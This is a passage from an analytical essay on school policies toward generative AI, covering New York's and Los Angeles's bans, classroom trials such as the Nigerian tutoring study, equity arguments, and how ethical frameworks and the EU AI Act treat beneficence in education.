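Teachers may still plan lessons with AI, but Samuels said at the press conference that they may not use it for grading or assessment. The transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), also includes the city's reasons. Samuels argued that children learn by getting hard problems wrong and trying again. Mamdani compared AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use safely but a sixteen-year-old can learn to use. He said he had not yet seen a study showing that AI benefits elementary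 or middle-school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stood to profit.

Mamdani was right that there is little good evidence of benefit, especially from American schools, but there is also little evidence of harm to young children. The Turkish trial took place in a high school, and the Chinese study of homework outsourcing covered grades 7 to 12. The case for applying the moratorium to a seven-year-old is based mainly on caution and on how children learn to read and count.

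The city will struggle to learn what the moratorium achieved, because it began in every school at once and left no similar group of pupils for comparison. The city could learn more from the high-school pilots. If teachers ask for more places than the city allows, it could assign them by lottery, which would be fair and would create a randomised trial.

Fortune (2026) reported that a majority of the City Council had asked for a two-year pause, and that the child advocacy group Fairplay thought the one-year version raised "serious concerns". Mamdani said the city would extend or amend the policy depending on the results. The city has changed its policy before. It blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the block that May. In March 2026 it proposed guidelines that left most decisions about student use to individual teachers. Samuels later admitted that the guidelines had "missed the mark",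 according to Tech Policy Press.

### Los Angeles, Chicago and Google Search

Los Angeles, which has the second-largest school system, announced a stricter rule the same day. Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* reports that the district barred an estimated 378,000 students of all ages from using generative AI on its laptops and tablets. Students aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after a lesson on "digital citizenship". The announcement surprised even school board members. According to K-12 Dive, the restriction applies for the 2026–27 school year while the district reviews how students use AI, and a committee will recommend a longer-term policy by the end of that year.

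Districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington have also blocked or limited AI tools, according to News From The States.

Chicago has discussed a longer ban. *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?* (Koumpilova, 2026) reported that 23 of the 45 candidates for the city's school board had pledged to adopt a three-year ban on AI for students and educators. The parents' group behind the pledge also counted 12 of the 21 sitting board members as supporters, according to Illinois Families for Public Schools' *Comments at the Aug. 27th Chicago Board of Education meeting*. But *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* (Kelleher, 2026) reported no mention of a moratorium when district leaders, who were still working on a policy, met a board committee on 3 December. The newly elected board takes its seats in January, according to WTTW News' *Meet the 21 Members of Chicago's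 First-Ever Fully Elected Board of Education* (2026).

The pledge's ban on AI use by educators is harder to defend than its ban on use by students, because a teacher who plans a lesson with AI is not skipping practice she needs. In the trial by Sungu and colleagues, teachers' use of AI left students less motivated. That result would justify limits on AI-made class materials, and perhaps training teachers to edit them, but hardly a ban on all AI use by teachers.

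In November, Google announced that schools could not use Google Search without its AI features, according to *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026). Kelly Gonez, who chairs the Los Angeles board's AI committee, called this an effort to "hold school districts hostage". On 1 December, parents from eight states sued to make Google remove Gemini AI from its education products, according to Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026).

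Under Google's terms, a district that wants to keep AI summaries away from nine-year-olds would have to give up a search engine the children use for ordinary research. Los Angeles has reportedly avoided this choice by blocking the summaries with another company's software, and Chicago officials promised on 3 December to install similar filters.

### The arguments over a ban

Many parents object to schools trying out unproven products on their children. Josephine Walker (2026), in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools*, quotes a campaigner who heard a parent call today's pupils "the guinea pig generation". The complaint is strongest against schools that adopt a tool without measuring its effects.

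Friedler and Turner Lee (2025) argue in *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It's Time to Ban Generative AI* that schools took years to recognise the harm phones did and should not wait again. They would ban generative AI for essays, homework, coding and study help until researchers know more, except in classes about AI itself. Friedler, who teaches computer science, describes students who got through introductory programming with AI and then sat in front of blank screens in a more advanced course, unable to start. This is one teacher's observation, but it fits the evidence that students who outsource early work struggle later.

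Another argument for a ban is that it treats pupils alike by giving them all the same rule. Illingworth (2026), in *My Six-Year-Old Told Me to Say No to AI*, opposes bans but thinks this argument is a good one. If a school allows AI with careful guidance, how well a child uses it will depend on which teacher she gets, how confident her parents are and whether they can afford a better version. Illingworth also points out that a district cannot lawfully hand children's data to a company it has not assessed, and there are hundreds of products to assess.

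Opponents reply that the same rule can affect pupils very differently. Janice Jackson, a former chief executive of Chicago Public Schools, told Walker that technology has many benefits for pupils with special needs and those learning English, and that schools "shouldn't throw that out". A district owes these pupils specific beneficence, so it is responsible for what they lose. If it takes away a chatbot that explained worksheets in Spanish, it should replace that help with a bilingual aide, a translated worksheet or a supervised tool. Without a replacement, a rule that protects other pupils does the most harm to those with the fewest alternatives.

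Part of the disagreement is about who should decide. Education Week (2026) quotes Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor, who sees a good argument for turning off the most troubling AI features. But she prefers school or community policies to a single rule for a district as large as New York. A school with many recent immigrants could decide differently from one with few. However, each school would have to assess the products itself, and the schools with the neediest pupils often have the least time for that.

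### Exemptions for disabled pupils and English learners

A school that bans a chatbot can keep much of its benefit, and still prevent most of the harm, by exempting pupils who have no other help. Suppose the chatbot lowers learning by 0.05 standard deviations (SD) for each of 900 pupils, and raises it by 0.3 SD for each of another 100, who have no other help. If the school allows it for everyone, the losses total 45 SD and the gains 30 SD. Banning it for everyone would prevent the losses but also the gains. Allowing it only for the 100 would keep the whole gain and cause no loss.

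The school first has to identify those 100 pupils. If its exemption reaches only 60 of them, and admits 50 others who would do better without the chatbot, the net gain is

60 × 0.3 − 50 × 0.05 = 15.5 SD,

or about half of what was possible.

New York exempts assistive technology for disabled pupils, and makes exceptions for multilingual learners and high-school career programs such as computer science. Disabled pupils qualify mainly through an individualized education program, the legal plan for a child in special education, or a 504 plan, which sets out accommodations for other disabled pupils. At the press conference, the mayor's education adviser, Ailish Brady, gave the example of pupils with severe cerebral palsy who type using a camera that tracks their eyes. These pupils would be exempt from the city's new limits on screen time. For English learners, she mentioned an app that translates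 between pupils, teachers and parents.

These cases are easy because eye-tracking software does not need generative AI, and an app that helps a mother talk to her son's teacher takes no practice away from him. A harder case is a dyslexic fifth-grader who wants a chatbot to put a history chapter into simpler words. This would help her learn the history in a history lesson, but in a reading lesson it would remove the reading she was supposed to practise. An exemption should therefore depend on what the lesson is meant to teach as well as on the pupil's diagnosis.

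Relying on formal plans also leaves out children whom nobody has assessed. Brady said that teachers could discuss other technology with the school's coordinator, which may help some of these children. But parents who know the system will probably get a plan for their child sooner than parents who don't.

Neither Dale nor K-12 Dive mentions exemptions in Los Angeles. Federal law would still require the district to supply any assistive technology that a pupil's individualized education program calls for. It also requires schools to help English learners overcome language barriers, but schools can choose how, so a district can meet that duty without a chatbot.

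Access may also help these pupils less than its supporters expect, because the tool may give them the empty praise that Tan and colleagues found in language models' comments. The school needs to check what the tool does for the exempted pupils.

### What a school ban achieves when pupils have AI at home

Neither city's ban stops a student from using AI on her own phone. Dale reports that Los Angeles cannot stop students from using AI for schoolwork on personal devices, though its filter works on any device where a student signs in to her school profile. When a reporter in New York asked about cheating at home, Samuels said that the city would help teachers deal with it and that the policy should start conversations between schools and parents.

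This is a serious gap, because the Chinese study linked most of the harm it found to homework. Illingworth argues that a ban could make things worse. A child with a laptop and a well-informed parent would carry on as before, but a child whose only supervised access was at school could still use AI on a phone, without supervision. He cites a late-2024 Pew survey of 1,391 American teenagers, in which 31 per cent of Black and Hispanic teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, compared with 22 per cent of white teenagers.

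The survey doesn't show where those teenagers used ChatGPT or whether an adult was supervising, so it doesn't prove that a ban would hurt Black and Hispanic pupils more. Supervision may have been rare, since more than half of teachers in an NPR/Ipsos poll that Walker reports said their school had given them no guidance on AI.

A school ban on AI protects younger children more than older ones. Lincoln Restler, a New York council member, said he had received dozens of complaints from parents whose children were learning to read by talking to AI programs. A six-year-old usually uses such a program because her school assigns it, so a ban removes most of her exposure and prevents the company from collecting recordings of her voice, which it might otherwise do. A sixteen-year-old probably already has a chatbot on his phone, which a school ban doesn't remove. This is a reason to prefer New York's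 age limit to a ban that covers all students, as in Los Angeles.

For teenagers, a ban on AI mainly protects classwork. Pupils who write an essay in class without AI get the practice, and their teacher can see what they can do. But if homework counts for much of the grade, pupils will still have a reason to have AI do it. To change that, the school would have to give more weight to supervised work, which it can do with or without a ban.

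Supporters often point to school phone bans as a precedent. Illingworth cites an American working paper which found that in schools using lockable phone pouches, phone use fell substantially but the average effect on test scores was close to zero. The comparison is imperfect, because phones distract pupils from work, while chatbots can do the work for them. But the paper does show that a school can reduce pupils' use of a technology without raising their scores.

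### After-school AI tutoring in Nigeria

The argument for access mostly concerns pupils who would otherwise have little help. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of AI with such pupils, a World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria. The researchers randomly chose which first-year senior secondary pupils, typically about 15 years old, could join an after-school English program in mid-2024. The others had no after-school program.

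The program ran for six weeks, with two 90-minute sessions a week. Pupils worked in pairs in a computer room with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. A teacher introduced each topic, gave the pupils a first question to ask the chatbot, and helped them as they worked. Afterwards, all the pupils took a test on paper.

Pupils offered a place scored 0.31 SD higher overall on a test of English, AI knowledge and computer skills. On English alone, the main outcome, they scored 0.23 SD higher, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. That is a good result for six weeks, and the test measured what pupils had learned rather than how well they performed with assistance.

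The researchers equated the 0.31 SD with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, a widely repeated figure. This implies pupils in such schools normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD in a year, so the comparison reflects how little they learn in class as well as how much they learned from the program. It does not mean that pupils covered two years of the syllabus in six weeks. For English alone, the same arithmetic gives about 1.1 to 1.5 years.

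The trial's biggest limitation is that a pupil who attended every session got 18 extra hours of English with a teacher present, while the comparison group got none. The trial therefore measured the whole program and cannot show how much of the gain came from the chatbot. A third group that spent the same 18 hours with a teacher and textbooks would have isolated the chatbot's effect. The trial was also short and took place in one city, so it does not show whether the gains would last or occur elsewhere.

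Older software has produced similar gains. In *Disrupting Education?* (2019), Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian used a lottery to offer pupils in Delhi free places at after-school centres. The centres combined small-group lessons with a program that adjusted its exercises to each child's level. After four and a half months, pupils offered places had gained 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi. The Nigerian program took much less time, but the similar gains suggest that extra practice at the right level may matter more than generative AI.

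A teacher ran every session of the Nigerian trial, so it cannot show that AI can make up for a shortage of teachers, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of this. Giving children technology without much teaching has a poor record. In Peru, Cristia and colleagues (2017) found that giving laptops to pupils in rural primary schools had no effect on their mathematics or language scores after about 15 months. The Nigerian result does suggest that a school with a few teachers, working computers and a reliable connection could use AI to give pupils more guided practice, but the schools with the worst teacher shortages often lack the computers and the connection too.

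The Nigerian trial counts somewhat against the American bans, though less against New York's moratorium, which covers younger pupils than those in the trial, than against the Los Angeles rule. That rule stops fifteen-year-olds from using a chatbot on school devices even with a teacher beside them. In New York's pilots, a pupil who uses Edia for 20 minutes a week will spend about 12 hours with it in a 36-week school year, less than the Nigerian pupils could spend in six weeks. If the pilots find no effect, it may be because pupils barely used the programs.

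### Equal access and equal benefit

EDUCAUSE treats access to AI as a matter of justice and wants it to be equal for students of every income. In one of its scenarios, a university cannot afford to give all students the premium version of ChatGPT. An undergraduate on a tight budget has an assignment that requires or strongly encourages generative AI, and worries that classmates who pay for a subscription will have an advantage. EDUCAUSE asks whether the premium version improves results and whether the university could offer shared access through campus labs or the library.

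The university can buy all students equal access to a tool, but they may not benefit equally. As in London and Heidari's model, how much each student benefits depends on what they do with the tool and what they already know.

Suppose the premium version raises a student's essay mark by 10 but lowers her exam mark by 8, because it does more of her thinking for her.

| Who has the premium version | Richer student: essay | Richer student: exam | Poorer student: essay | Poorer student: exam |
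|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| The richer student | 80 | 52 | 70 | 60 |
| Both | 80 | 52 | 80 | 52 |

If only the richer student subscribes, the poorer one can fairly complain about the essay marks, although she is learning more. If the university buys her a subscription too, their essay marks are equal again, but her education becomes as bad as his and she loses 8 marks in the exam.

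Derek Parfit raised a version of this problem, known as the levelling-down objection, against the view that equality is good in itself. If the sighted went blind, people would be more equal in one respect, but nobody would be better off. Similarly, equal access to a tool that harms learning doesn't help anyone learn. In the table, the poorer student does gain something, because a higher essay mark might help her win a scholarship. But she needs the subscription to get that mark only because the university lets it affect grading. The lecturer could instead require everyone to use the same free version, or grade an essay written in class. Either would cost much less than 10,000 subscriptions.

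If the premium version raised exam marks by 8 instead, the university would have a strong reason to pay for it, or at least to lend it to students who can't afford it. The university therefore needs evidence about learning to tell whether the student on a tight budget is missing a benefit or avoiding a harm. Friedler and Turner Lee make a related criticism of companies and funders that describe equity as access for working-class students. They think poorer students are equally entitled to protection from the misuse of AI.

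### Who gains and who loses

Studies disagree on whether AI helps weaker or stronger students more. In Nigeria, pupils at every starting level benefited from one program, but girls and pupils who had previously done better at school gained the most. If the whole city had adopted the program, average scores might have risen while the gap between strong and weak pupils widened. In Delhi, weak pupils had been making almost no progress in ordinary classes, but they gained about as much as strong ones from software that started at each child's own level.

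AI that supports a human tutor may help the pupils who have the weakest tutors. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 American pupils from underserved communities. The AI suggested what to say next, and the tutor decided whether to use the suggestion. Pupils whose tutors had the AI were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of lower-rated tutors. But in the trial by Sungu and colleagues, the students of weaker teachers did worse. One possible reason is that the American tutors got advice while working with a child, whereas the Turkish teachers mostly used AI to prepare materials.

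A district that bars pupils from using AI themselves could still allow the kind of help that Wang and colleagues tested, because the pupil deals only with a person. This would suit some of the pupils who lose most from a ban, such as a child whose tutor speaks no Spanish or has never taught anyone with dyslexia.

New York City limited its pilots to general education classes, so they exclude disabled pupils who are taught separately. The pilots therefore will not show whether AI helps many of the pupils for whom the city made exceptions. To find out what those pupils gain from an exemption, the city would have to follow them too and compare them with similar pupils who got the same amount of extra help from a person.

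## How ethical frameworks for educational AI use the principle

Some ethical frameworks for AI in education include beneficence as a principle, some restate it as an educational goal, and others list only protections against harm. The difference matters to a school district that consults them when deciding about a chatbot, because a chatbot can be private, secure and fair without teaching pupils anything.

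### Frameworks that name beneficence

In its 2025 guidelines, EDUCAUSE defines beneficence as "the act of doing good", cites the Belmont Report, and puts the principle first in a list of eight. The guidelines are for college and university leaders, who may adopt all or some of them, or adapt them. Under beneficence, EDUCAUSE wants each university to form an oversight committee, train people before they start using a tool, assess its tools regularly and check that they work fairly for all groups of students. It also wants universities to prefer applications that fit their own values over those driven by commercial interests.

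A university could follow all this advice without deciding what counts as a benefit. EDUCAUSE cites early-warning systems for at-risk students as an example of better support, but after running one for ten years, Wisconsin could not tell which responses to a high-risk label had worked.

Barnes, Danish and colleagues wrote *Toward Ethical and Just AI in Education Research* (2024) for researchers and developers who build educational AI. They are computer scientists, learning scientists, designers and ethicists at American universities, and the US National Science Foundation funded their work. They group the usual long list of principles under justice, respect and beneficence and, like the Belmont commissioners, include the duty not to cause harm in beneficence. They put justice first because a system built on past data tends to repeat past unfairness unless its designers prevent it.

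Barnes and colleagues ask designers to draw a "reflection map", which traces a tool from its underlying idea, through its interface and classroom use, to measurable outcomes. Designers start by asking what AI would do that another technology, or an activity without technology, could not. If the answer is nothing, the project could end before anyone builds anything. Designers must also consider families, teachers, society and the environment, so a tutoring program's electricity use counts against it.

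The phrase "context-appropriate beneficence" comes from the World Digital Education Alliance's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2026). Scholars from Zhejiang University, Beijing Normal University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote it for teachers, learners and institutions at every level of education, in any country, and Chinese and foreign experts reviewed it. The document states that educational AI exists to promote people's all-round development, and that where, how and how much to use it should depend on how people learn, ethical norms, and what teachers and students need. It adds that each country may choose the technology that suits its circumstances.

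That principle alone would rule out very little, since a government can say that almost any policy suits its circumstances. The authors make it more definite by sorting uses of AI into three categories. Some of their examples are:

| | Prohibited | Restricted | Encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | Using AI in tests and final exams | Finding information that pupils then rework themselves | Projects, programming and art |
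| Universities | Writing the core original chapters of a thesis | Sorting literature or finding errors in code | Preparing large sets of research data |
| Vocational training | Making the key judgements when certifying people for dangerous jobs | Improving a process in simulation before doing the work by hand | Solving real engineering problems with simulations |

The framework also contains some firm rules. For example, a university may not find a student guilty of misconduct based only on an AI detector's result, and must let her defend herself and appeal.

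Under the framework, education authorities should review the categories every one to two years with technical experts, teachers, students and the public. Reviewers should consider how reliable the technology is, what it achieves in education and whether people accept it. A prohibited use must prove safe in a local pilot before it can become a restricted one. A restricted use can become an encouraged one, recommended to a whole school system, without a pilot if there is a plan to teach people the skills it needs.

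### Benefit as an educational goal

*AI & Education Scoping Project* (Adams and Lemermeyer, 2021), carried out with the Alberta Teachers' Association, compared five sets of guidelines for schools and noted what each offered under beneficence. Only a report for the Australian government used the word. A draft by UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, referred to supporting children's development and well-being, and a World Economic Forum workshop referred to recognising developmental science in policy. The Beijing Consensus, published in 2019 by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, covered beneficence only under other headings.

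The fifth set was the Institute for Ethical AI in Education's *The Ethical Framework for AI in Education* (2021), where the nearest equivalent to beneficence is "Achieving Educational Goals". Anthony Seldon, Priya Lakhani and Rose Luckin launched the British institute in 2018 and planned to close it after two and a half years. Its staff interviewed experts, held eight round tables (three for young people) and brought together more than 200 people at an online summit. Most of the money came from Microsoft, the schools company Nord Anglia, and the publishers Pearson and McGraw Hill. The framework ends with promotional pages from these sponsors, including a McGraw Hill advertisement for software that monitors students during tests.

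Despite its sponsors, the Institute demands a lot from companies. Its framework gives people who choose and buy AI for education nine objectives, each with questions to answer. Before buying a product, a school must name the educational goal, explain how the product could achieve it, say how the school will measure the result, and get evidence from the supplier. Afterwards, the school must check whether the product is working and, if it isn't, whether the problem is the design or how people use it. When a system predicts that a student will fail or drop out, the school must try to prevent it and must not penalise her for something that hasn't happened. That rule would have forbidden the plan at Mount St. Mary's to push out freshmen who seemed unlikely to succeed.

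An earlier summary, *Towards a Shared Vision of Ethical AI in Education*, from the Institute for Ethical AI in Education (2020), was stricter. It proposed using AI only where there were clear indications that it would benefit learners, and never where the risks to them were "at all significant". The Institute admitted that it had not yet defined what counted as a benefit or a tolerable risk. In the final framework, it asked schools to define the benefit themselves, and the nine objectives don't include this limit on risk.

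The foreword to UNESCO's *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* (2023) refers to using AI "for the primary interest of learners". The guidance recommends that governments protect privacy and consider an age limit, and that schools and universities check that a tool is ethically and pedagogically appropriate before using it. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes it as UNESCO's first global guidance on generative AI in education.

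In September 2026, education ministers meeting at UNESCO adopted a declaration that goes further. They represented 25 countries, including Brazil and the United Kingdom, according to Panamá América's *Países de Unesco se comprometen a vigilar el uso de IA* (2026), or 23 according to 穆 (2026) in *联合国教科文组织在数字学习周发布《部长声明》*. The ministers agreed to prepare teachers before introducing AI and to try to work out its full cost in advance, including the cost of switching to another system later. They also promised to get better at evaluating the systems their schools use and to stop using them where necessary. UNESCO is still developing its advice, and it invited comments until 15 October on subjects including age-appropriate AI, learner safety and procurement, according to Downes (2026) in *Global consultation on education in the age of AI*.

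### Why the EU's experts dropped the principle

In December 2018, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published draft ethics guidelines for AI. The draft had the same five principles as Floridi and Cowls, including beneficence, or "do good", meaning that AI should improve individual and collective well-being. The final guidelines, published in April 2019 after a public consultation, left out beneficence and listed four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

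The final guidelines do not explain the change, but comparing the two texts suggests that the experts found beneficence too demanding to require of every developer. They still described AI as a means to human flourishing and included "societal and environmental well-being" among their seven requirements, but they based that requirement on fairness and the prevention of harm. They also described the four remaining principles as imperatives that developers should always try to follow. Developers can reasonably be expected to avoid harm whatever they are making, but it is harder to demand that everyone who makes a spam filter or a card game improve human well-being.

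If that was the experts' reason, it makes sense for rules that cover all AI, since a card-game company, for example, owes its players little beyond not harming them. It does not apply to schools, because they owe their pupils specific beneficence.

Writers on education have nevertheless produced lists without the principle. Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical principles for artificial intelligence in education*, looked for a global consensus in six documents from UNESCO, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the European Commission and the European Parliament. They sorted the terms in these documents into 39 codes, and the codes into seven principles:

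- governance and stewardship;
- transparency and accountability;
- sustainability and proportionality;
- privacy;
- security and safety;
- inclusiveness;
- human-centred AI in education.

"Prevention of harm" is one of the codes under security and safety. None of the 39 codes is about whether a tool improves learning.

Nguyen and colleagues' method may explain part of this result. They built their codes from the wording of the documents, so a benefit mentioned only in an introduction could easily be missed. Adams, Pente and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical principles for artificial intelligence in K-12 education*, started instead from eleven principles that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena had found in general AI guidelines in 2019. Beneficence was one of them, and Adams and colleagues also found it in school guidelines. Only 41 of the 84 general guidelines mentioned it.

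| Framework | Treatment of beneficence | Main audience | What it offers or requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Ethical AI in Education (2021) | Restated as achieving educational goals | People who choose and buy AI for education | Questions to answer before and after buying |
| Nguyen and colleagues (2022) | Left out | Policymakers, developers, institutions, teachers and students | Seven general principles |
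| Adams and colleagues (2023) | Named among the principles schools share with other fields | People who write school policy | Four more principles specific to schools |
| UNESCO (2023) | Restated as the interest of learners | Governments and institutions | Checks on tools before use |
| Barnes and colleagues (2024) | Named, with non-maleficence inside it | Researchers and developers | Reflection maps and records of how data and models are used |
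| EDUCAUSE (2025) | Named first of eight | University leaders | Oversight committees, training and regular assessment |
| World Digital Education Alliance (2026) | Named, and dependent on context | Teachers, learners and institutions | Three categories of use, with regular reviews |

### What the law requires

These frameworks are not legally binding, but the EU's AI Act is. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI in schools and universities that infers people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. A university in the EU could not legally use the emotion-reading systems that Han and colleagues showed to Australian students.

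The Act also treats AI as high-risk when schools or universities use it to:

- decide who gets into a school or course;
- evaluate learning outcomes, including to steer what a student learns next;
- assess what level of education a person should receive;
- watch for cheating during tests.

A program that grades essays is therefore normally high-risk, and a tutor that tests students to choose their next exercise probably is too. A general chatbot that explains a proof on request probably isn't. A detector that checks essays written at home may also fall outside the high-risk list, because the wording about cheating refers to tests, although a false accusation does the same harm over an essay as over a test.

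The Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to manage risks, document how the systems work, make them suitably accurate and allow people to oversee them. Schools must assign competent staff to that oversight, and public schools must assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before first using a system. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027. Until then, pupils whose essays are marked by a machine depend mainly on data protection law, which restricts important decisions made by a computer alone.

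None of these duties requires a system to benefit anyone. A company could sell an accurate, well-documented grading program that teaches pupils nothing and still comply with the Act. A public school's rights assessment must describe who might be harmed and how, but need not show that anyone will learn more. The European Commission updated its guidelines for teachers in 2026 to explain the Act, but they are not binding (Digital Watch, *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*).

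The UK's Department for Education comes closer to requiring a benefit in England's schools, but with less legal force. In January 2025 it published safety expectations for generative AI products in schools, covering harmful content, privacy and testing, among other things. A year later it revised them as product safety standards and added cognitive development. Suppliers should now design products that lead pupils towards an answer in steps instead of giving them a full solution by default. The standards are not legislation, though some restate legal duties. Schools in England must have regard to the government's guidance on keeping children safe, which has referred them to the department's work on product safety since 2025.

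Balduino (2026) reports in *Letramento digital precisa vir antes de uso da IA, diz Unesco* that Brazil's education ministry has approved rules that prohibit pupils in the first years of basic education from using AI and guide its use in secondary and higher education. UNESCO was among the organisations that helped draft the rules.

### Whether the principles are too vague

Critics of ethical frameworks complain that the principles are too vague to base any decision on. The ordinary chatbot in the Turkish trial is a good test of this complaint, because it improved pupils' practice scores but lowered their exam scores. A useful framework should give a school some reason not to adopt the chatbot.

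Under the seven principles of Nguyen and colleagues, the school could probably approve the chatbot if it was secure, fair and open about its data. To reject it, somebody would have to argue that lost learning is a harm that belongs under security and safety. With the questions from the Institute for Ethical AI in Education, the result depends on the goal the school writes down. The chatbot meets the goal of "better homework", but it fails if the goal is "pupils who can solve equations alone", because the school then has to test pupils without it. The World Digital Education Alliance wants education systems to restrict or veto services that might make learners mentally lazy. This addresses the right concern but could also apply to a calculator.

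The criticism therefore holds for lists of principles alone but is less convincing against frameworks that add questions or rules. However, more specific rules are more likely to be wrong. The English standard on leading pupils towards answers in steps fits the results of the Turkish trial, but in the trial by Cao and colleagues, immediate answers with explanations worked better than hints. A department that writes such a detailed rule needs to revise it as evidence comes in, as the Alliance proposes to do with its categories.

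### Whether they overlap and need a ranking

Some principles within each list overlap. EDUCAUSE lists justice separately from nondiscrimination and fairness. It also separates beneficence from the assessment of risks and benefits, although the Belmont commissioners treated that assessment as the way to apply beneficence. Barnes and colleagues put autonomy under respect but discuss the right to refuse an AI tool under beneficence. Nguyen and colleagues have separate codes for explicability and explainability, and for responsibility and accountability.

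Overlap between the principles does little harm if a committee uses them as reminders, but it distorts the result if the committee adds up scores. If a university gave tools up to five points for each of EDUCAUSE's eight principles, a tool that helped nobody could still score 30 out of 40. It would get no points for beneficence or for the assessment of risks and benefits, but full marks for the other six. EDUCAUSE does not recommend scoring and advises universities to consider the principles together.

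That advice gives a university no ranking of the principles to use when they conflict, but some frameworks do. The Institute's 2020 proposal ruled out any significant risk, whatever the benefit, and the Alliance's prohibited category similarly rules out particular uses.

Such a ranking can deny students help they need. The girl from Ecuador who uses a chatbot to explain her science worksheets in Spanish may learn English more slowly as a result. If that risk counts as significant, the 2020 proposal would require taking away the chatbot, even if she had no other way to understand the science. Cases like hers support Gillon's view that principles are better without a fixed ranking. A ban on one well-understood use, such as AI in a final exam, is easier to defend than a ranking that applies to every case.

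### Whether education needs its own values

Holmes (2022), in *Ethics of AI in Education*, finds that existing work on AI ethics deals mainly with data and how computers analyse it. He and his co-authors have argued that educational AI also raises questions about the purpose of learning, the choice of teaching method, the role of teachers and access to education. For example, teachers may disagree about whether a pupil should practise for an exam or learn to think for herself. A tutoring program may serve one aim at the expense of the other, and a school can't work out which to prefer from a general list of AI principles.

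Adams and colleagues identified four principles that they consider unique to schools: pedagogical appropriateness, children's rights, AI literacy and teacher well-being. Whether these are new depends on how broadly one reads the older principles. To decide if a tool is pedagogically appropriate, a school has to ask whether it suits the way its pupils learn, which is much the same as asking whether it will benefit them. In the 2021 project, Adams and Lemermeyer classified the Institute's "Achieving Educational Goals" under both beneficence and pedagogical appropriateness. Barnes and colleagues list pedagogical appropriateness as part of beneficence.

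Defenders of general principles can therefore reply that schools need to specify beneficence, as doctors do, and that a new list for every field would only produce more overlap. Their reply seems right about pedagogical appropriateness. AI literacy also seems to be a condition of autonomy, since a student who does not understand a tool cannot make an informed decision about it.

Listing teacher well-being as a separate principle is useful because beneficence covers teachers as well as students, but a committee thinking only about students might forget them. It also helps to distinguish benefits to teachers from benefits to students, so that a university does not count its teaching assistants' saved time as a benefit to students. The Alberta Teachers' Association, which helped to fund and run the 2021 project, had an obvious interest in this principle, but that is no reason to reject it.

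### Children's rights

Some writers would start from children's rights instead. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989), which every UN member except the United States has ratified, gives everyone under 18 rights to education, privacy, rest and play, and to a say in matters that affect them. It also requires that their best interests be "a primary consideration" in decisions about them. International bodies still use this approach. UNESCO, UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) describe education as a human right and a public good, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO, UNICEF and ITU publish Charter for Public Digital Learning Platforms*.

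If a child has a right, someone has a duty to her, and she or her parents can complain if that person fails to meet it. It is also hard to justify trading a right for a gain elsewhere. Suppose a company's reading program raises six-year-olds' scores by 0.1 standard deviations, and the company sells recordings of their voices to advertisers. A committee that weighs benefits against harms might decide the reading gain is worth it. Under a rights-based approach, the company would have to stop selling the recordings, however well the program works.

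Rights violations can also be easier to detect than benefits. In 2022 Human Rights Watch examined more than 160 online learning products that 49 governments had endorsed during the Covid-19 pandemic. It found that nearly nine in ten handled data in ways that infringed children's rights or put them at risk. It could establish this by studying the software and its data traffic, without waiting for exam results.

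Defenders of principles reply that rights have to be balanced too. A school that records which exercises a child gets wrong intrudes slightly on her privacy to teach her, and the Convention does not specify how much recording is too much. "Best interests" is no more precise than beneficence, and because it is only "a primary consideration", other considerations can outweigh it. The Convention also does not protect most university students, who are adults.

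The rights-based and beneficence-based approaches are closer than this dispute suggests. Kelleher argues that a duty of specific beneficence gives the person it is owed to a claim to help. If so, a pupil's right to education and her school's duty to teach her largely describe the same obligation. The language of rights is more useful than that of beneficence to a parent who wants to challenge a school, but less useful to a teacher choosing between two lawful tutoring programs when one teaches slightly more, because neither program violates anyone's rights.

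### An ethics of care

The ethics of care starts from relationships. The philosopher Nel Noddings argued that caring for someone means attending closely to that particular person's needs, and that caring is complete only when the other person recognises the care and responds to it. Prinsloo and Slade have applied the ethics of care to learning analytics, and it is one of the themes in UNESCO's *AI and the future of education*, a 2025 collection of 21 essays.

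From the point of view of an ethics of care, many of the frameworks assess the wrong things. A university could satisfy its oversight committee by sending every flagged student a polite, accurate and unbiased email. But if a student feels that nobody has noticed her, the university has not cared for her in Noddings's sense. An ethics of care also explains what a university loses when lecturers stop asking students how they are because a model now checks on them.

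Critics point out that people care most readily for those they know and like. A lecturer may notice when a student who speaks up in class is struggling, but miss it when a quiet student is. She still has to divide her time fairly, which requires a principle of justice. Caring teachers can also be biased, as the research on teachers' comments to minority students showed.

Beauchamp argues that principles and virtues are compatible, and that a good professional needs both. A district buying software for 50,000 pupils cannot have a caring relationship with each of them, so it has to rely on general rules. Those rules are little help to an adviser talking on the phone with one flagged student. The district can still follow one practical instruction from care ethics, which is to find out before buying a product how much time with teachers it will add or remove.

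### Whether any framework has changed practice

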